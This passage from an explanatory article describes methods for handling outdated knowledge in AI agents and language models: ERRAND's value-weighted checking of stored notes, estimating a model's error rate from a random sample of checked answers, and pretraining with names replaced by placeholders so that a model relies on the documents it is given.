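$$\min\{\,q\,\ell,\;(1-q)\,g\,\}.$$

With $\ell = g = 1$, this is 0.02 when $q$ is 2% or 98%, and 0.5 when $q$ is 50%. The agent can keep using a note that is almost certainly true and stop using one that is almost certainly false, without checking either. ERRAND also accounts for how often the agent uses the note, how long the result of a check will stay useful, and how many actions the check takes. Some checks take no extra actions, because the agent's work already shows whether a note still holds.

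The researchers tested this in a simulated world of sites and paths, with a Qwen3 8B agent, 26 notes and 2,000 steps. When nobody maintained the notes, the agent succeeded on 86% of the steps that used a true note and 6% of those that used an outdated one. The table shows overall success on the steps where maintenance could matter, with checking limited to 12 actions per 100 steps.

| Method | Success |
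|---|---|
| No checks | 51.1% |
| Notes known to be outdated removed, no checks | 53.8% |
| Random checks | 60.8% |
| Checks on a fixed schedule | 61.4% |
| Immediate checks, without weighing their value | 61.9% |
| ERRAND | 71.9% |

For the second row, the researchers told the agent exactly which notes were out of date, information no real system would have. Removing those notes barely improved overall success because the agent still lacked the current facts. Even a model that could perfectly detect its outdated beliefs would often still need to search for current information.

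ERRAND's success rate fell by 13 percentage points when its estimates of the chance of a change were uncalibrated. Another method scheduled its checks using published figures for how long facts last. Its success rate fell from 68% to 47% when the simulated facts stopped following those figures, while ERRAND's stayed between 67% and 70%.

On a narrower measure that counted only the steps where the agent used its stored knowledge, ERRAND led the best real alternative by just 1.5 points. With a 4-billion-parameter agent, it led by 2 points in overall success. Maintaining 26 notes, each about something the agent can inspect, is also much easier than maintaining the facts in a model's weights, which are not listed anywhere and have no record of when they were last checked.

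### Measuring the error rate with a random sample

Someone who wants to know what share of a model's beliefs are wrong does not have to rely on the model's estimate. They can draw a random sample from a fixed list of questions, collect the model's closed-book answers and check them against current sources. If $x$ of $n$ answers are wrong, the estimated error rate and its approximate 95% margin are

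$$\hat{w} = \frac{x}{n}, \qquad \text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{w}(1-\hat{w})}{n}}.$$

If 12 of 100 sampled answers are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 6% and 18%, or between 7% and 20% by a more exact method. If the model had estimated that 3% of its answers were wrong, this sample would be good evidence that it was overconfident, but an estimate of 10% would be compatible with the sample.

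The margin of error depends mainly on the number of checks, not the length of the list. A hundred checks give about the same margin for 10,000 beliefs as for a million. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks, and reducing it to 1 percentage point at this error rate takes about 4,100.

The sample must be random, because checking only answers given with low confidence, or those that users complain about, would usually make the error rate look too high. Evaluators can check some kinds of fact more often than others, but they must then weight each kind's error rate by its share of the full list. Suppose 20 of 50 opening hours and 1 of 50 birthplaces are wrong. If opening hours make up 10% of the list and birthplaces the rest, the overall error rate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2%, or about 6%, not the 21% in the combined sample.

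An error rate measured on a random sample, unlike a confidence score, includes stale beliefs and errors learned from bad sources as well as invented answers, provided the sources used for checking are reliable. Sampling does not identify the errors outside the sample, and its result also goes out of date. Checking the same beliefs again six months later would show how many had changed.

### Training models to recall less

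A more radical approach is to prevent the model from learning most facts and make it depend on the documents it receives. In July 2026, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues tried this in *Knowledgeless Language Models* by replacing names in the pretraining text with placeholders. A sentence about Barack Obama's birthplace might become one about "PERSON184", with another placeholder for the place. The placeholders are consistent within a document but not between documents, so the model can learn how sentences about people and places work without linking facts to particular names. Software makes the same replacements in each question and its documents, then restores the real names in the answer.

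The researchers trained pairs of small models, with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, on the same text, one model with names and the other without. The next table compares two 1.7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 10 billion tokens. In the first row, the models answered without looking anything up. In the other rows, they could use a Wikipedia search tool to answer questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches.

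| Measure | Ordinary model | Trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book answers on LAMA, a test of simple facts | 27% | 2% |
| Questions on which the model searched | 41% | 56% |
| Score for answers with the search tool | 38 | 45 |
| Answers not supported by evidence | 22% | 13% |

The model trained without names recalled almost nothing but made better use of supplied text. Its confidence was also more informative when it had a document to read, with an ECE of 0.08 instead of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.80 instead of 0.76. But it searched on only 56% of the questions, although it could answer very few from memory. Removing a model's knowledge evidently doesn't ensure that it searches when it needs to.

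The main drawback is that the model also loses facts that never change. A model that has to look up the capital of France will be slower, and it will have no stored answer if the search fails. The method is also much less effective on an existing model. When the researchers kept training an ordinary model on text without names, its closed-book accuracy fell only from 34% to 29%, whereas a model trained that way from the start scored 3%. They fine-tuned their models for each test and used at most 20 billion tokens of pretraining text, far less than commercial models use, so it is unclear whether the gains would persist at that scale.

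A model that recalls so little has little outdated knowledge of its own, but the documents it reads can still be out of date. When Cohen and colleagues added irrelevant or misleading sentences to the supplied text, their model scored 83%, compared with 79% for the ordinary one. A page that correctly gave the pool's closing time as 9 pm two years ago is a harder case, because nothing on it may look wrong. A model that remembers nothing about the pool would have even less reason to question the page.
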